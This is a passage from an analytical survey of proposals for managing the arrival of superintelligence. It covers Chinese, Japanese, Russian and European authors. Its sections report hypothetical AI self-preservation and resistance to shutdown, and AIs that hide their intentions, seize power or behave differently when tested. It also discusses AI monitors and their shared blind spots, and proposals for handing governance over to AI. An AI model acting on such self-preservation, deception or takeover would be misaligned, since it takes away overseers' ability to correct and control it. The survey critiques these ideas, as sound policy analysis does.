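The last of these goes far beyond WAICO's powers and could be a way to carry out the slowdown Zeng proposes. The third could answer a question that Xi left open in his 2026 speech. The writers criticise export controls that some countries impose on others, but they would accept international rules on computing power and, in their appendix, on chips. They might therefore support limits that applied equally to China and the United States, although they do not speak for the Chinese government.

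Under the emergency brake, countries would act together once someone had identified a potentially catastrophic or strategic risk, but the writers do not define the threshold or say who would decide that a model had crossed it. They want experts to handle routine risks and national leaders to handle the gravest ones. Leaders would have the authority to stop a project, but rival governments could argue while it continued. To discourage countries from breaking commitments or leaving, the writers propose regular assessments that affect a country's international reputation. Damage to its reputation may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

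The writers treat unequal access as part of the same problem. They cite UN figures showing that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven had joined them all. They also report that, relative to income, the processors needed for AI often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as developed ones. They propose development funds, shared technology and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building AI capacity. Leading developers would bear more of the burden of assessing frontier risks, and countries affected by their models would have a right to supervise. These measures would distribute access and influence among countries but do not cover how people would live if AI did most of the work.

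The report also differs from the co-alignment paper in its end state. It calls for AI to remain "consistently under human oversight" and to serve humanity, as Xi does, while Zeng and colleagues imagine AIs that claim rights and help write the rules. Human oversight could come first and shared rule-making later, but governments would then need to decide when to switch and whether the AIs should have a say.

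## Chinese scholars who dispute the usual framing

Zeng Yi treats superintelligence as a real prospect and asks how people should prepare for it. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks it may never arrive and that the United States is making a bad bet on it. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, expects it but argues that scientists and regulators have misunderstood the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University stays closest to official policy, and has a theory about why people in China fear AI less than Europeans and Americans do.

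### Di Dongsheng's case for cheap AI

In *China's AI Strategy*, the English version of a September 2025 essay, Di compares American AI research to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. He says American developers expect a general-purpose language model to reach sudden enlightenment, after which it would match or outdo the best experts in every field and speed up its own evolution. Its owner would then immediately win the contest with China. Di thinks capability may keep approaching this point without ever reaching it. He suspects that the dream of superintelligence mainly comforts American companies that are losing ground to Chinese rivals.

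He likens Chinese AI to a skilled old craftsman. Thousands of firms improve the tools and processes of mines, ports, hospitals and hotels, and they have paying customers from the start. His example is MegaRobo Technologies, an unlisted company that automates laboratories for drug and chip makers. In its factory café, two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day while the human "manager" restocks supplies.

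Di knows that DeepSeek and others are building general models too. He values them because they give their models away, which undermines American hopes of a monopoly. He compares this to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". The countryside here is the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. Di thinks whichever country trains its AI on their data and earns money from them will improve its AI faster, so he wants Beijing to win these markets with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure, "even at a loss if necessary".

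That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because Di praises Chinese companies for relying on revenue from customers, then asks the state to help subsidize those customers. This is also a costly bet, funded by the Chinese treasury. Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces Di's essay for English readers, suggests that China may have an AI bubble of its own, in an economy that tolerates inefficiency and falling profits. Di's claim that Chinese companies uniformly choose open source was also doubtful, since Alibaba appears to have kept its strongest model proprietary that same month.

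His account of the race itself is uneven. He expects China to catch up in chips because American sanctions pushed it to build its own supply chain, and he points out that slow growth in electricity generation could hold back American data centres. But his argument about algorithms relies on a supposed ethnic gift for mathematics, and his evidence is photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams. He is more convincing when he worries that American salaries will draw China's best researchers away.

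### The bubble forecast against the 2026 figures

Di predicted that speculation in AI and digital currencies would become hysterical between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse. He compared 2025 to 1999, near the end of the dot-com boom. He wrote that most well-known AI companies, apart from Nvidia, which sells the chips, had little prospect of profit, and that debt, valuations and orders tied Nvidia and its largest customers together. He advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

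Share prices have since fallen, in line with his view. In November 2026 the seven largest American technology stocks had lost more than $4 trillion in value in a month and a half, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia was 48 per cent below its peak for the year. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) reports Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh's view that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that the fate of the larger AI bubble is still unknown. The S&P 500 had fallen 11.6 per cent from its record, a much smaller drop than in the dot-com crash, when, as Di recalls, the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost more than 70 per cent.

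Spending has not fallen with share prices. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. Their combined plans for the full year barely changed between July and October and stand at $720–740 billion. Three of the four had negative cash flow that quarter (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026), so they increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders who are losing patience.

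Revenue is the evidence that least fits Di's argument. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Its net loss of $80.7 billion is weaker support for Di than it appears, because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that grew as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss was $693 million, and computing costs fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. Customers are clearly paying for AI, but it is unclear whether they will pay enough, since Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Spread evenly, that would be about two and a half times its annual revenue at the first-half rate, though some of the agreements are conditional.

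Di seems to have predicted the fall correctly but not its cause. He thought the bubble might burst when investors realised that superintelligence was not coming. According to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), few investors doubted demand by the end of 2026, but they were asking whether companies could afford the loans, construction and power for enough data centres to meet it. Di had also expected lower American interest rates to prolong the boom, but in 2026 the Federal Reserve raised them for the first time since 2023. One episode does support Di, who recommends competing on price. AI stocks fell in July after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper model.

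Di's flattening curve also hasn't shown up so far in METR's measurements of task length or in OpenAI's cyber ratings. Progress could still level off, but a stock market crash would be poor evidence that it had, because Di himself says that a new technology's solid growth begins only after the hype subsides. A crash might delay superintelligence simply by cutting off the money for data centres.

### Work as a privilege

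Di is more pessimistic about jobs than about share prices. He thinks AI will destroy jobs without replacing them, because robots will build and repair the robots. Cars, by contrast, put coachmen out of work but created far more jobs for drivers, mechanics and road workers. In the United States, general models mostly threaten arts graduates and programmers. China's applied AI will affect science and engineering graduates more, so Di thinks the common advice to study those subjects may be mistaken. Singer shares this worry about graduates who did everything expected of them.

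Having a job would then be a privilege. Most people would contribute by consuming, or by offering others what Di calls "emotional value". Humanity would divide into people who control AI and people controlled by it, and Di would judge whether a country was truly socialist by how far apart the two groups lived. Marx expected abundance to bring distribution according to need, but Di predicts that the groups that most alarm the rulers will get the largest benefits. He calls this "distribution according to disruption", a pun on the socialist principle of distribution according to work.

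The AI in this forecast, which would leave most people without work, from writers to engineers, would come close to the usual meaning of AGI. Di's scepticism therefore applies mainly to the step from AGI to superintelligence. He does not explain why such systems could not take that step themselves by doing AI research.

He describes the distribution problem more bluntly than most of the English-language plans, but offers no dividend, tax or insurance scheme to solve it. He says only that the countries with the most flexible institutions will cope best. He also proposes no technical route to safety and no means of verification. He wants other countries to adopt Chinese products, including surgical systems and "even military operational systems", but does not consider what should happen if they fail or escape control.

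### Three premises about AI risk

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) published their report on superintelligence in Shanghai on 17 July, the day Xi spoke there. They argue that current accounts of AI risk rest on three premises, which an English summary calls continuism, hierarchism and instrumentalism (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released*, 2026).

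Continuism is the belief that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems, which do one kind of task, through general AI to superintelligence. The Fudan writers object that this view leaves out several breaks: AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, humans are no longer the only ones who know things, and the basic conditions of human life change. If the Fudan writers are right, the faults in today's chatbots will be a poor guide to superintelligence.

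Hierarchism sorts AI systems and their dangers into levels, such as the six steps in Google DeepMind's scale of capability or the four tiers of risk in the European Union's AI Act. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues note that the technical standards for the Act's high-risk tier were not ready on time. They also complain that such scales jump from one level to the next without showing how a small risk grows into a large one.

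Instrumentalism is the view that AI is a tool for making people more efficient, and that harm comes from misusing it or relying on it too much. The Fudan writers call this short-sighted, because they define superintelligence as having first-person experience, knowing how to preserve itself and acting on its own account. They describe its arrival as an "ontological event", the philosopher Zhao Tingyang's term for a historical event large enough to change the structure of a civilisation and the way people exist. The resulting "ontological risk" differs from existential risk, the usual English term for dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. Everyone might survive but live in a way that earlier people would hardly recognise as human.

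These objections are a bigger problem for regulators than for the English-language plans. Scher and colleagues already expect that progress could suddenly accelerate, and Kokotajlo's central fear is an AI with goals of its own. Plan A is more vulnerable to the objections because it relies on expert-level AIs to work out how to align stronger ones. If there is a real break between expert-level AIs and stronger ones, much of that work might not carry over.

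### Risk inside a relationship

For an alternative, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues turn to the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces, from the intimate "bubble" of mother and child to whole nations. They argue that a person and an AI can form such a space too. Because the AI gradually changes what the person believes, feels and wants, the danger grows inside the relationship. Yang and colleagues call this "spherical risk". The normal method of estimating how likely and how bad a harm would be doesn't work here, because the person whose interests are at stake is changing.

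This idea is useful because Zeng's plan lacks a way to tell manipulation from legitimate changes of mind. But the Fudan report's main example undermines its argument about breaks. An American man became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and later killed himself, and his father has sued Google. Whatever part Gemini played, it is not a superintelligence. If an ordinary chatbot can already create spherical risk, the danger is building up gradually, much as a continuist would expect.

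### A contract with superintelligence

The Fudan writers want humans and AI to live under what they call an intelligent contract. States usually make agreements out of fear or need, and leave them once they are strong enough. Humans and AI would keep the new contract because it helped them both live well. It would have little in common with blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that execute automatically and cannot interpret vague terms or forgive mistakes.

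They illustrate the mechanism with a rescue system that must break down a door to save someone inside, even though another rule forbids it to damage property.

1. The system monitors its own work for signs of moral difficulty, which the Fudan writers call friction.
2. It measures friction by comparing its own predictions with those of a calibrated reference model. For each new item, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that each model gave to what actually came next, subtracts the reference model's figure from its own and adds the result to a running total. An audit begins when the total passes a threshold.
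3. It marks the conflicting rules as both true and false. In ordinary logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction, so a system that had to obey both rules could justify any action. A logic with four values (true, false, both and neither) isolates the conflict.
4. If the system cannot show that the two rules agree at some higher level, a small language model explains the problem in plain words to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, which decides.
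5. The decision becomes a new rule for the system.

The second step has a serious flaw because it measures surprise rather than moral difficulty. If the system gave the next word a probability of 10 per cent and the reference model gave it 20 per cent, the total would rise by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and 11 such words in a row would pass a threshold of 7. An unfamiliar dialect might therefore trigger the audit, while a common injustice might not, because the system had seen it many times. The method would also fail with a superintelligence that predicted events better than its reference model did, because the total would fall and the audit would never start.

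The committee is also poorly suited to emergencies. The rescue system would have to wait for a ruling while the door stayed shut, so suspending the conflict would in practice settle it in favour of property. The procedure makes more sense for slower decisions, such as setting the rules for lending or for allocating hospital beds.

An "ethicist AI" would look after the contract as a whole. It would map people's moral judgements to find where they cluster. The Fudan writers expect people from different cultures to form one cluster on theft and two on abortion, and they want the contract to leave room for both sides where opinion splits. The AI would look for compromises that no party could improve on by acting alone, which game theorists call Nash equilibria. It would also test the contract against extreme scenarios, such as the exhaustion of the world's resources. If it found a fault, the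 most it could do would be to call all the parties together to renegotiate.

Superintelligences would take part in those talks, each with one vote, the same as a human who had refused all technological enhancement. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey, since humans could not force it to. But equal votes give it no stronger reason to obey, and Yang and colleagues themselves say that the strong tend to leave agreements. They also don't say how to count voters who can copy themselves, though a system that made ten billion copies could outvote humanity. It is unclear how these votes fit with the committee, which is supposed to keep the final decision in human hands.

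The Fudan timetable is short, with six months of preparation, a year of regional trials, and worldwide expansion by the end of the third year. One target is to detect more than 90 per cent of moral conflicts, but nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many the system missed. The writers also want governments to act early, and they cite the ancient story of the physician Bian Que, who warned a ruler about an illness while it was still in his skin. They match each stage of the disease to a stronger response, from ethical guidance at the start to the law at the end, although in the story Bian Que flees at the last stage because the ruler can no longer be cured.

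As a transition plan, the report is strongest on the end state and on who settles ethical disputes. It has no procedure for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, or for stopping one that broke the contract. It also has little on how to divide the wealth such systems would produce.

### Xue Lan's partner under control

In an interview with People's Daily at the end of July 2026, which Pekingnology (2026) has translated, Xue divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and disruption to society, and finds loss of control the most worrying. People often describe AI as a partner, he says, which means that humans are not its masters and that it must never become theirs. He himself thinks humans must still keep ultimate control and never delegate value judgements to AI.

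An AI that humans can always overrule is only a partner in a limited sense, so Xue presumably means that the two would cooperate in daily work while humans kept a veto. His interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, tested this by asking whether people should accept a law of physics that an AI discovers and experiments confirm, but that no human can understand. Xue replied that the crucial question was what relationship humans would have with AI, and did not say whether people should accept the law. People could still switch the machine off, but they would depend on knowledge they could not check, and their veto would gradually become harder to use.

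Xue is firmer about self-improvement. If AI began to improve itself continuously without human engineers, nobody could know how capable it would become, and he says this stage "must be avoided". Eddie Wu of Alibaba presents a similar stage as his goal. Xue sets a clearer limit than China's economic planners have, but a plan would need to define what counts as human involvement, because an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day without understanding them is still involved in some sense.

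When Yang Qiaochu asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger again but did not answer. He thinks China and the United States may be the only countries with the resources to build the largest models, so both would have to accept his line. Yet he sees little reason to expect more from Washington at present, and WAICO, which he supports, does not include the United States. He also says the wealth from AI should not go only to the companies behind it, but he does not propose a way to share it.

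### Does industrial history explain the fear of AI?

Xue says that China has some of the world's most positive attitudes to AI because the technologies of the earlier industrial revolutions were already mature when they reached the country. Europe and the United States went through those revolutions first-hand, he says, and the painful adjustments remain in their collective memory.

He offers no evidence for this link, and his own description of Western worries does not fit it well. He says people in Europe and the United States fear fake content and loss of control, whereas the memory of mills and steam engines should make them fear for their jobs and towns. Data centres are a more recent source of some of the hostility. Many places voted on measures to restrict them in the American elections of November 2026, according to The Standard.

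The Chinese half of the claim is weak as well. Industrial change in China has been painful within living memory. State enterprises laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, though more because of economic reform than new machines. If people there are more hopeful about AI, a simpler explanation may be that new technology has come with rising incomes for most of them.

This history has not kept Chinese experts from worrying either. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, although he later argued for building stronger defences rather than slowing progress. The views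 of a few scientists don't show what the public thinks, but many of these statements come from speeches to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners.

A proper test would compare China with other countries that industrialised late using imported machines, such as Japan and South Korea, and allow for differences in recent growth. Xue says that China is now in the leading group and must find its own way, as Europe and the United States once did. If his theory is right that first-hand experience of disruption makes people afraid, Chinese people should become more afraid of AI as it spreads through the economy.

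## Complete plans by individual authors in China, Japan and Russia

Di Dongsheng, Yang Qingfeng and Xue Lan each deal with part of the transition to superintelligence, but three other authors have tried to deal with nearly all of it. Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, classified the possible solutions in 2019 with two American co-authors. In June 2024, Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, proposed a field of research for a world that people no longer control. Weibing Wang, an independent researcher in China, posted a plan of more than 100 pages in December 2024 that comes closest to covering all seven elements.

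### One safe AI or a safe world

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) divide proposals into local solutions, which align or confine one particular AI, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They found that most earlier proposals were local, and much of the Chinese technical work is too. Even if the Shanghai AI Laboratory kept its own models on the 45-degree line, or Zeng Yi taught an AI empathy, another developer could still build a dangerous system.

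They sort the global solutions into four classes:

1. No AI: governments ban AGI or prevent its use in some other way. The MIRI draft treaty is a temporary version of this, aimed at superintelligence.
2. One AI: the first superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another.
3. A net of AIs: many systems police one another, so that no rogue AI can take over.
4. Humans inside AI: people become part of an AI system or use it to augment themselves.

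Each class implies a different route from one safe system to a safe world. If a laboratory used the first superintelligence to stop all the others, it would have to give that system power over every rival developer, and the system would have to stay aligned as its power grew. A net would require many developers to adopt the laboratory's method, so that safe systems could outmatch an unsafe one. A ban could start without an aligned AI, but governments would need one before they could safely lift the ban.

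Turchin and colleagues warn that not every local solution can grow into a global one safely or ethically, so researchers should consider how a method would spread before they choose it. They think two methods might spread safely and ethically. One is teams of people and AIs, and the other is the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of AI services, in which many systems each do a limited job and none acts as an all-purpose agent.

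Turchin and colleagues also list possible outcomes. In "Last man", at least one human survives, possibly as a computer copy or in a "zoo". In "AI survivors", a group lives on and may partly rebuild civilisation. In "No AI", a ban holds or the technology never advances far enough. In "Better now", civilisation continues in almost its present form after AI arrives. The list is useful because if a plan's only stated goal is "human survival", that could mean any of these outcomes.

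*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier draft by Turchin and Denkenberger, calls the four classes "levels", which suggests a sequence. The published paper calls them groups, which fits better because the choice among them depends on unknowns such as the speed of AI progress. A catalogue like this helps most with the end state, who builds and decides, and enforcement. It cannot supply a timetable or triggers until someone chooses one of its options.

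### Many specialised AIs

In Turchin's terms, Wang (2024) chooses a net of AIs and keeps a ban in reserve. In *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence*, he argues that an AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if it had harmful goals, hid its intentions and held great power. He proposes one defence against each condition. Alignment should prevent harmful goals, and monitoring by people and other AIs should expose hidden intentions. "Power security" should stop an AI from seizing computers, money or weapons, or manipulating people. Power security matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove the other two defences.

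Wang thinks a superintelligence might breach all three, so he adds four ways of balancing power: dividing it among AIs, dividing it among people, restricting AI development and making people more intelligent. He thinks the first two matter most and might make the others unnecessary. The whole plan has 47 measures in 11 categories, and he rates them by benefit, cost and likely resistance.

Wang mainly disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He reads Bostrom as expecting a single AI to end up making the world's most important decisions, and he thinks people can avoid this by building specialised systems. An AI that managed large investments would have only average human intelligence and no access to weapons. A household robot would be no stronger than a person. A brilliant research AI would need other AIs or people to collect information and run experiments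 for it.

In replies on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, Wang predicts that the market may produce this arrangement by itself. He says nobody needs an AI that excels at everything, just as nobody needs one person to be a Nobel laureate, a president, the richest man in the world and an Olympic champion. So far, however, developers have sold general-purpose models for almost every kind of work. Wang answers that technologies first gain capabilities and only later become cheap, and that specialisation will come in the second stage.

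Wang's measure of the balance of power is weaker than his economics. He scores AIs from 0 to 4 on five kinds of power: intellectual, informational, mental (influence over people), financial and military. An average person scores 2 on each, or 10 in total. An AI more intelligent than all of humanity could score 4 for intellectual power and still have a lower total than an average person. Wang concludes that his specialised AIs would generally remain weaker than people overall, though he admits in a footnote that a simple sum does not capture true power. But in his catastrophe scenario, a very intelligent AI uses its intelligence to acquire money, influence and weapons. Only the security measures would prevent that, and he proposed balancing power in case those measures failed.

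Each AI would pursue the goals of its developer and user, but common rules would take priority. A user could ask for help earning $100 million, but the AI would have to earn it legally. Some rules would apply worldwide, and others would vary by country or field. AIs could not copy themselves, rewrite their own programs or resist an authorised shutdown.

One reader of Wang's forum post, *A Solution for AGI/ASI Safety*, objected that an AI forbidden to lie could still steer a person by choosing which true things to say. Wang replied that an equally intelligent AI monitor should detect this. Such monitoring works only if the monitor is trustworthy. Wang recommends using AIs from different suppliers to make shared faults less likely. This helps with accidental flaws, but less with systems that have learned the same bad behavior from similar data.

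### Dividing control among people

Many independent AIs would offer little protection if one company managed them all, so Wang would separate five powers over each system: writing the rules, developing the AI, evaluating it, monitoring it and using it. Another organisation would operate the system and share out the revenue. Monitors would receive part of the developer's and evaluator's income if they found a real fault, but would pay the developer if they raised a false alarm. Foreign evaluators and monitors would also check each system, so that no government could quietly control all the organisations.

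Wang claims that one honest organisation would be enough to block certain dangers even if the others were malicious. For example, an honest evaluator would keep a malicious AI from reaching users. But the evaluator would also have to be competent, which is a lot to assume when some current models behave differently once they recognise a test.

Wang is much less generous to AIs than Zeng, whose symbiotic society would protect their privacy. He would deny AIs life, liberty, property and privacy even if they became conscious, because each of these rights would make them harder to inspect or shut down. Yet he would consider letting them vote and hold office, because he thinks they are more impartial than people, as long as they had less combined decision-making power than humans. This would undermine part of his own plan, because developers can change an AI's program and so could use AI voters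 to give themselves extra votes.

### When to slow down

Wang argues for slowing AI development because the benefits of more intelligence run out while the risks keep growing. Once a car drives itself safely and comfortably, for example, a smarter AI adds little. He thinks customer service will reach this point with weak AI, and translation and law with basic AGI, while fundamental research could still gain from superintelligence. He therefore wants governments to promote AI at first, become neutral as it nears AGI, and then restrict it. He adds that close to superintelligence they might have to halt development until safety measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

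He lists six things that governments could restrict:

- computing power, by limiting chip production, tracking chips with GPS, capping each organisation's total or rationing electricity to data centres
- algorithms, by supervising frontier projects and limiting what researchers publish
- data, by requiring permission to train on material from websites and users
- money, by limiting investment in leading companies and taxing them more
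- talent, by banning job advertisements for AI work other than safety and paying experts to retire early
- applications, by controlling which industries may use AI and on what scale

Wang's restrictions on talent are rare in other plans and would directly affect people's careers. He suggests withholding social security services from new employees of AI organisations, except perhaps those working on safety. His ranking of applications also needs revision, because it treats psychological counselling as low-risk, which the chatbot case in the Fudan report calls into question.

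Wang says the restrictions must apply worldwide, or the countries that adopted them would fall behind. His convention would let members buy advanced chips from each other without "unreasonable prohibitions" and inspect each other's compliance. Nobody in a non-member state could have the chips. American export controls already divide countries in a similar way, but Wang would divide them by their willingness to accept inspection. A poor country without the means to regulate AI might be excluded too, so he asks the major powers to help such countries set up regulators.

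Cooperation would spread from friendly countries to the great powers and then to everyone else. It would also deepen in four steps, from shared safety research to controls on dangerous technologies, international supervision and finally joint limits on development. Wang expects governments to take each step as the danger becomes more obvious. This is a plausible account of how governments behave, but the plan puts the limits last, when the leading countries would have most to lose by stopping. Wang also leaves the threshold for an "advanced" AI system "to be determined", so governments could argue over when the stricter rules should begin.

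When a reader asked why an international system would succeed with AI after failing to prevent wars, Wang answered that he was not sure it would. He said that restricting AI would be much harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments might need proof that the danger was greater before they cooperated. He thought it might not be possible to convince people until AGI arrived.

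### Safety and freedom

These controls would limit what people may buy, publish and do for a living. Wang accepts this and argues that freedom depends on safety. In a pandemic, for example, people may be afraid to go out even if no law forbids it. He argues that governments must at a minimum secure humanity's survival, and wants them to take freedom into account once they have done so.

This rule settles only the easy cases. Nearly everyone would accept a limit on chip purchases if it were certain to prevent extinction. Real decisions would involve uncertain risks, and a government allowed to invoke human survival on weak evidence could justify almost any restriction. Wang warns against excessive constraints but does not say who could overturn them.

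Wang proposes replacing open-source AI with a "trustworthy technology sharing platform". Anyone could upload a model, but users would need a relevant job, a clean criminal and credit record, and a guarantor who was already a member. If a user leaked a model, the platform would expel both the user and the guarantor. The system would probably reduce misuse, but it would also exclude self-taught programmers, people with debts and independent researchers like Wang.

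Wang touches on all seven elements but is strongest on the technical route, the division of authority and verification. For timing, he relies on forecasts by American executives that AGI or something like it would arrive in 2025 or 2026. On distribution, he says that separate goals for separate users avoid the need to weigh everyone's interests, but concedes that this may increase inequality. He mentions a universal basic income only as one possible use for taxes meant to slow AI companies down.

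### Preparing for lost control

*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) plans for a world in which Wang's defences have failed and superintelligence has the dominant influence. Yamakawa calls this subject Post-Singularity Symbiosis. He accepts that superintelligence might take more than a century, that people might decide to halt it, or that someone might find a way to control it. But he considers it prudent to prepare, because AI is advancing quickly and these alternatives are difficult.

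Its first premise is that superintelligence beyond human control is very likely to arrive. The second is that, if it lasts, it will want to preserve its own software and hardware, because a system that stops existing cannot achieve its other goals. The third is that people should keep as many of their present values as those conditions allow.

Yamakawa proposes three areas of research. The first, analysis, is meant to show what a superintelligence would want and how it would make decisions. Researchers would simulate societies of AI agents to see which values emerge, and look for causes of instability such as scarce resources. They would also estimate what people are worth to an AI, as workers or as a source of culture, and when it would stop needing them.

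In another paper, Yamakawa (2024) used language models to judge how hard it would be for AI systems to maintain themselves without people. He found that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century from current technology, but that human help could speed it up significantly. People would therefore have bargaining power, which they would lose by cooperating. The figure is a rough guess because it depends on the models' general knowledge.

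The second area, guidance, should produce ways to influence a superintelligence for the better. Yamakawa wants to encourage it to care about all intelligent life, and to build a brain-like AI that people can understand, to act as an interpreter. He also considers threats, including electromagnetic weapons and a bluff that humanity has many kill switches, but warns that such methods could destroy trust. The bluff is also unlikely to fool a superintelligence, because the paper describing it is public.

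The third area, human enhancement, is mostly about adapting society. It should produce new forms of education, economic systems for a world with less work, and principles for survival. The ten draft principles include preserving culture, protecting human dignity "even under the control of AI" and spreading power so that no single AI dominates.

### From research to a movement

Yamakawa's later work is more optimistic about what an uncontrolled AI would do. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) introduces a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", which holds that advanced AI may come to adopt benevolent values under certain conditions. In June 2025 Yamakawa published a manifesto that calls for treating AI as a partner instead of a servant. He explains in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that he then began a series of public discussions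 because some people hesitated to sign it. On 1 January 2026 the AI Alignment Network (2026) announced an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Yamakawa, to continue the work.

*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises Yamakawa's practical proposals. In an "AI immune system", AIs would monitor and control rogue AIs, much as in Turchin's net. A mutual benefit treaty would provide for joint defence by humans and AIs. Decentralised human groups that AIs trusted would help lead the change from human-led to collaborative and then to AI-led governance. Asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa suggested that AIs could use as a model the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods. This might give AIs a reason to study people, but the reason would no longer apply once they had learned what they needed.

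The programme is strongest on the end state, and since 2025 it has also included an order of steps and some ideas for enforcement. Its technical route and its treatment of work and wealth are sets of research questions. Yamakawa gives no date. His change to AI-led governance would need a test like the one before Plan A's handover, because AIs that wanted power would also have reason to behave well during the collaborative stage.

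### Could planning for defeat make it more likely?

The most serious objection to Yamakawa's approach is that it could weaken the effort to keep superintelligence under control. Researchers and money might move from preventing a loss of control to adapting to one. Politicians who heard that people could live with an uncontrolled superintelligence might see less reason to stop companies from building one, and companies could use the same argument against regulation.

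Yamakawa comes closest to replying when he calls the programme humanity's "last bastion of survival", to be used if other measures fail. If people halt superintelligence or learn to control it, they may never need the results. He also includes alignment research in the programme because he considers it important but insufficient. A commenter who defended *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* on LessWrong went further, reading it as implying that more resources should go to alignment and control. That commenter was answering a different criticism, that people could coexist with superintelligence as equals only if they had already solved alignment or control.

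The reply works well for much of the research. Preparing for a disaster does not usually make people want less effort put into preventing it, and studying how AI societies become unstable could even help to prevent one. The reply works less well where Yamakawa's proposals would help superintelligence advance. He wants early investment in basic physics so that a new superintelligence can become more intelligent as fast as possible, partly in case of threats from extraterrestrial civilisations. *Life revolution scenario*, an earlier paper by Yamakawa and Matsuo, proposes ceding leadership to a society of digital life so that life itself can last. For someone who holds that view, losing control is closer to a goal than an emergency. The programme would be easier to defend if he separated preparations for failure from steps that make AI rule more likely.

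### Readers and influences

Three anonymous reviewers assessed Turchin and colleagues' paper before a journal published it. Wang's preprint has not been peer reviewed and was still in its first version in August 2026. In a friendly discussion of his forum post, several commenters praised the plan's scope, but some admitted that they had only skimmed it or not read it. One asked for more detail on how to carry out the measures. Another pointed out that even a careful company would struggle to notice when it should pause, to keep its projects stopped and to prevent impatient staff from leaving. Wang suggested moving those staff to safety work, but conceded that this would not fully solve the other problems.

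Yamakawa has built an organised following but attracted little interest on LessWrong. The only comment on his 2024 proposal came from Yoshinori Okamoto, who wrote another version of it with Yamakawa and Hayashi, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*. Okamoto announced that the programme's first workshop would take place in March 2025 at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in the United States. Forum readers gave the manifesto 7 points and a related post on survival strategy minus 2.

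All three draw heavily on English-language work. Wang and Yamakawa both start from Bostrom's account of why an AI might seek to preserve itself and use the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist in California. Wang also takes ideas from the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Yamakawa says that Japanese culture has undoubtedly influenced his programme, but does not say how. Neither he nor Wang cites Turchin's survey, and Wang does not cite Yamakawa, although both want AIs to police one another.

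## Proposals from continental Europe, India and the African Union

Wang, Turchin and Yamakawa have detailed ideas about superintelligence but no power to carry them out. European, Indian and African governments have some of that power, but they host few or none of the leading laboratories, and their plans are mostly about obtaining advanced AI. In Europe, campaigners and the Catholic Church have written more than officials about what might happen if AI surpasses people.

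### A CERN for AI

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose a similar public institution for AI. The institution would aim to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up its useful applications.

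Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start, and eventually to be able to advance the world's most capable systems. These aims could conflict, because a laboratory that governments judge by its economic results has a reason to release a profitable model before the safety research is finished. They expect resources to shift towards projects with quick results, so they would reserve at least 25 per cent of spending on computing and staff for basic research, such as interpretability and systems with mathematical limits on their outputs.

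The research structure borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would first defend their plans to experts during a three-month trial. They could then award grants and choose partners with little interference. Most would coordinate work at universities and companies across Europe, but sensitive projects would stay with in-house teams in secure buildings. Under the proposal, the institution would count as a success even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Each programme would last five to seven years, a long time in a field where the strongest models change every few months.

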